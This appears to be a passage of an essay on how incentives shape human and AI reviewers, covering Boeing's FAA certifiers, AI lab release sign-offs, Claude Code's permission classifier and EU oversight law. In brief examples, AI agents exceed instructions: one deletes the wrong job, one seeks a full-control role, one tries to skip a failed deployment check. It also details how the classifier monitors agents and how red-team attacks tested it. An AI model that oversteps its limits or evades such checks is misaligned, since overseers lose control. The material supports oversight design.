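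*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern by combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity barely changed. The shift was considerably larger in experiments with feedback after every answer than in those with none. However, the experiments also differed in other ways, and the smaller experiments found larger shifts, which may mean that some experiments with weaker results were never published.

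Summaries after a block of answers had no clear effect, though all the evidence on them came from one publication. Caruso and colleagues also describe a mammogram task in which summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report a tumour. An employer shouldn't mislead its reviewers, but it can send a monthly report instead of a message after each approval. A useful report would show each known miss with the evidence on the screen at the time, along with the wrong denials from second reviews. It should also include the employer's estimate of how few wrong approvals it will discover, so that reviewers don't assume an approval was correct because no error was reported.

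The timing of accountability also matters. A reviewer who knows before deciding that someone may ask for their reasons can still read the file more carefully or change their mind. If the request comes as a surprise after the decision, they can only defend what they did and may become less willing to admit a mistake. The auditors in Gujarat knew in advance that someone might repeat any of their readings, so they could respond by measuring properly.

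Reviewers who know in advance that they must explain their decisions can still decide badly if they also know which answer the questioner wants. A reviewer who must explain every decision to a product manager eager to launch will find it easiest to approve. Requiring explanations only for denials adds work to denying. An employer could instead ask for reasons on a random sample of approvals and denials, and have someone judge those reasons by what the reviewer could have known at the time. This would give reviewers an incentive to think before approving or denying, even when the outcome never becomes known.

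## Making denial cheaper and the reviewer more independent

Scores and bonuses increase the reviewer's penalty for a wrong approval. An organisation can also make denials easier. In the reviewer's formula, halving the friction of a denial lowers the threshold for denying as much as doubling the chance of tracing a wrong approval, and it doesn't require anyone to find out which approvals were wrong.

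### Options between yes and no

A reviewer who can only approve or deny must either let a doubtful request through or stop work that is probably fine. Examples from Anthropic suggest other answers a reviewer could give:

- Ask for evidence. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. A reviewer could ask who owned that job.
- Approve a narrower action. Someone wanted read-only access to billing data, and Claude reached for a role with full control of the account. A reviewer could grant the read-only role.
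- Send the request back with a change. After a deployment failed a check, an agent tried again with an instruction to skip the check. A reviewer could tell it to fix the failure.

Asking is worthwhile across a wide range of risk. In the database example, a wrong denial cost the company $100 and a wrong approval $10,000. If a question costs $10 in delay and the answer shows whether the request would cause harm, asking is the company's cheapest choice whenever the chance of harm is between 0.1% and 90%.

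If a question causes the reviewer a fifth as much friction as a denial, then with the earlier numbers, the reviewer would start asking at about a 7% chance of harm. With only two options, they approved everything up to 25%. The company would still want questions about many requests that the reviewer approves, but the gap between their thresholds would be much smaller.

The answer should come from files and logs rather than the agent's own account. Anthropic removes Claude's messages from what its permission classifier reads, so Claude can't talk it into approving. When the company tried including those messages and the output of Claude's tools, the classifier did worse on cases where Claude had exceeded its instructions.

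### Time, help and credit for saying no

When a schedule leaves no time for rework, every denial can look like a failure. Suppose a team plans 40 changes in a week, each needing 15 minutes of review, and the reviewer sends back one in ten, each needing two hours of rework. That takes 10 hours of review and 8 hours of rework. If the schedule allows only 10 hours, each denial makes the team late, and everyone can see that the reviewer caused the delay. If it allows 18 hours, the reviewer can deny the usual number of changes without making the team late.

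A fast second opinion would help reviewers who are unsure. In workshop discussions, the experts who checked an AI's grading for Faas and colleagues said they wanted to exchange views with other overseers and found checking every test ineffective and frustrating. The discussions didn't test whether exchanging views would improve their decisions. If a colleague takes on half the friction of a denial, the first reviewer's threshold also halves, as long as the first reviewer stays fully responsible for wrong approvals.

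An employer can also record denials as completed work. If a dashboard counts only finished changes, an hour spent investigating and denying a request looks like an hour lost. But the credit for a denial has to be smaller than the trouble it causes the reviewer, or the reviewer gains by denying anything that carries the slightest risk.

### Aircraft certifiers on Boeing's payroll

Small credits won't help much if the person who wants approval also influences the reviewer's pay. Boeing is an unusually well-documented example. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of the company's employees to inspect aircraft, approve designs and witness tests on its behalf. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which a panel of government, airline, union and industry experts completed in 2024, lists more than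 1,000 of them. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the regulator.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a survey Boeing conducted of its certifiers in November 2016, while they were working on that aircraft. Of the respondents, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had encountered it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and their dual role as company experts and FAA representatives.

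| Year | People who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Over 520 | 39% perceived undue pressure, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it |
| 2019 | Not stated | 44% reported undue pressure, 37% feared retaliation |
| 2021 | 32 | 35% raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence |
| 2022 | About 710 | 49% said interference had eased, 45% saw no change, 6% said it was worse |

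The 29% figure comes from a letter by the committee's DeFazio and Larsen, and the 2019 and 2022 results come from AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that Boeing sent the 2022 survey to about 1,000 people and 71% replied. Broderick's *Survey Flags Concerns Within Boeing’s FAA Designees* reports that nearly a quarter still feared retaliation for raising safety concerns.

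The 2021 figure, which Levin reported in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, is much weaker evidence because the FAA spoke to only 32 of about 1,400 employees, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. That makes 35% about 11 people. They described pressure that wasn't always overt and could come from fellow engineers trying to stay on schedule.

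People can feel pressure without giving in to it. One of the 32 said, "I feel undue pressure but I stand up to it." The surveys therefore support the premise that denials bring trouble, but they can't be used to count the wrong approvals that resulted.

Individual decisions are also hard to interpret. In 2017, Boeing knew that an alert meant to warn pilots when sensors gave conflicting readings didn't work on most 737 MAX aircraft. The House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing employee representing the FAA agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. But neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety, so the employee may have made an honest judgement.

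In a later case, FAA (2025) found that a Boeing employee outside the certification unit had pressed one of its members to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the aircraft didn't comply with the standards.

### New reporting lines and old bosses

The FAA blamed the organisation as well as individual managers. Its investigators alleged that employees in two certification units had reported to managers outside the approved structure from 2017 to 2019. A 2021 letter quoted by Stars and Stripes (2021) described a structure that gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence".

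By then, Congress had made it unlawful for supervisors to interfere with the certifiers (U.S. Code, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, 2020). Interference includes threats, harassment, and other duties that conflict with certification work. In 2021, Boeing separated the management of the certifiers' unit from Boeing's own design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise certifiers with concerns.

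The FAA panel, which drew on more than 250 interviews, concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. It also found several ways in which a certifier could still suffer for saying no:

- Managers could retaliate through salaries and through the rankings used for furloughs.
- Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.
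- An engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over their pay and career, took part in the yearly audit of their certification work.
- Some certifiers who raised concerns reported a change in their managers' behaviour or new assignments they hadn't asked for.

When the panel asked for measurements of whether the reforms worked, Boeing provided none. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonus in 2022, so the managers above the certifiers had fairly little money at stake in safety. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) reported that in a May 2024 survey of Boeing employees, only 47% responded favourably to a statement that schedule pressure didn't lower their team's standards. The survey was not limited to certifiers.

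Moving reviewers to the regulator's payroll wouldn't necessarily free them from pressure. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. FAA safety staff also reported pressure to accommodate industry in a survey covered by AVweb's *Survey Says FAA Inspectors Feel Pressure To Accommodate Business*. One respondent compared meeting Boeing to bringing "Nerf weapons" to a knife fight, Shepardson reported. However, only a quarter of the 7,000 employees responded, and the discontented may have been more likely to respond.

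The FAA has directly compared the two kinds of signer. From September 2025, Boeing and the regulator alternated weeks issuing the final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. FAA (2026) reports comparable production quality findings in both sets of weeks over eight months. In July 2026, the FAA gave Boeing back the authority to certify all of these aircraft.

This is encouraging, since the same company built the aircraft and only the signer changed. However, Boeing knew that its authority depended on the results, so its certifiers had an unusually good reason to be strict. Similar findings could also mean that the factories worked equally well in both sets of weeks, whoever signed. And the comparison covers the last step of production, while the crashes involved a flawed design. Government auditors have also called the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production "not effective",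 according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024), and Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) describes a new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers.

### Who signs off on an AI model's release

AI companies decide for themselves whether most of their models are safe enough to release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group studies the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework.

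The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, before going ahead. Staff could report breaches anonymously to the officer, or to the board if the report concerned the officer. Anthropic promised to protect staff from retaliation and ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public.

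In both companies, the people who advise against a release work for a chief executive who also has to answer for delays. A board can overrule the chief executive, but only if it learns about the disagreement in time. If every objection went to the board automatically, the objector wouldn't have to go over the chief executive's head.

Boeing's experience also suggests that a promise not to retaliate is hard to enforce when the retaliation is a missed promotion or a duller assignment. An AI company could have someone outside the product organisation set its safety reviewers' pay and, before each release, survey the reviewers anonymously about pressure. The surveys would at least show whether reviewers expected trouble for saying no.

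### Adding a second signer

A company that doubts one reviewer is enough may require two people to approve each request. If each reviewer would catch 80% of harmful requests and their errors are unrelated, the pair catches 96%. The pair also wrongly denies more harmless requests, nearly 10% if each reviewer alone would deny 5%.

A company can end up worse off with two reviewers than with one if each relies on the other. Two careless reviewers who each catch 50% of problems would together catch 75%, while a single careful reviewer would catch about 80%. The pair does better only if each catches more than about 55%. Shared blame makes carelessness more likely, as in the earlier example of managers who would refuse almost nothing once several of them had to sign.

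Signers may also miss the same things. Anthropic's testers, for example, would have caught almost nothing that the classifier missed. A second signer helps most when that person has different knowledge, can't see the first decision and reports to a different manager. A company could also give each signer a separate question, such as whether the code works or whether customers' data stays private. This makes each signer's responsibility clear but leaves only one reviewer per question.

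### Asking people less often

Reviewers can read more carefully if they see fewer requests. Suppose a developer sees 2,000 requests a month, two of them harmful, and catches 14% of the harmful ones because they barely read. They stop an average of 0.28 harmful requests a month. If software sends them only the 100 requests it rates riskiest, which include 80% of the harmful ones, and they now catch 60% of the harmful requests they see, they stop 0.96 a month. The 0.4 harmful requests a month that the software doesn't send them go ahead without review, so the benefit depends on how well the software recognises risk.

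Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions roughly this way. Anthropic lets Claude read and search files freely and edit files inside the project, since the developer can review and undo those edits. A classifier examines most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

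Aviation regulators divide their work by risk too. For the 737 MAX-7, FAA (2026) reports that the agency itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other new, complex or safety-critical areas.

The weakness of sorting by reversibility is that someone has to notice a mistake before they can reverse it. A developer can easily undo an edit that crashes the program, but may not discover one that creates a security hole until an attacker does.

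An organisation can also limit what an agent can reach. If an agent works on a copy of the database that costs $300 to restore, the company's own threshold for denial rises from 1% to 25%. A reviewer who denied only above 25% would then make the decisions the company wanted. Anthropic notes that a sandbox takes a lot of maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

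### Letting a classifier decide

Unlike a human reviewer, a classifier doesn't get bored or dread an argument with a colleague. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason to Claude, which usually finds another way, so a wrong block typically means one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

One objection is that a classifier only moves the lean toward approval into its settings. The company that chooses the settings hears from customers whose work the classifier interrupts, but may never hear about a leak. A lenient setting also affects every user, not just one reviewer's team.

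Anthropic's published figures show how much the setting matters. Its classifier has a fast first stage that errs toward blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first flagged. The classifier blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Actions beyond the user's instructions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

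If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the first stage alone would be the better choice when a missed dangerous action costs more than about 780 times as much as a wrong block. At 10 cents per retry, that threshold is $78, far less than the cost of a deleted production database. But this calculation leaves out the effect on users. With the first stage alone, a session would reach its limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 under both stages, and the user would then be back to clicking through prompts. The miss rates are also rough because they come from only 52 cases.

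AI reviewers can also reject too much, as the suspicious checkers in *Beyond Accuracy* did. The worst of the five models wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations that came without an account of the checking, and 96% of those with the most elaborate account. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described cut the 96% rate to 65%. The model was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one, so its confidence score couldn't filter out the mistakes. Two other models barely reacted to the longer accounts.

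Even so, a classifier's errors are much easier to measure than a person's. A company can run thousands of cases with known answers through it overnight, count both kinds of mistake, change the setting and repeat the test. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack auto mode, strengthened the classifier, and let Apollo test it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across the old and new attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic didn't report whether the stronger classifier also blocked more harmless actions, so we can't tell whether it got better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones or just blocked more of both.

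Measuring the errors doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone still has to decide how many missed leaks to accept to avoid one wrong block. A product team making that choice would have much the same incentives as a reviewer under deadline. Publishing both error rates and having people outside the product team approve changes to the setting would make a lenient choice harder to hide.

### What European law requires

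Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates human oversight of high-risk systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of seven sets of technical requirements that apply mainly to providers, the companies that supply such systems. These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

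Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system, a tendency the article calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, the article generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

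The article doesn't mention reviewers' pay, deadlines, workload or managers, partly because it is addressed to providers, who design the software but don't employ the people using it. Article 26 does require organisations that use a high-risk system to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could interpret "support" to include enough time and protection from retaliation, but the text doesn't explicitly require either.

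Awareness of automation bias would do little to help a reviewer who approves because rejecting takes more work. In the recruitment systems that Punzi and colleagues examine, software ranks the applicants and a recruiter makes the final decision. A recruiter who doubts the shortlist has to go back through the résumés it left out, while accepting it takes no extra work. Article 14 requires that the recruiter be able to reject the shortlist, but the employer can still set a hiring target that leaves no time to do so.
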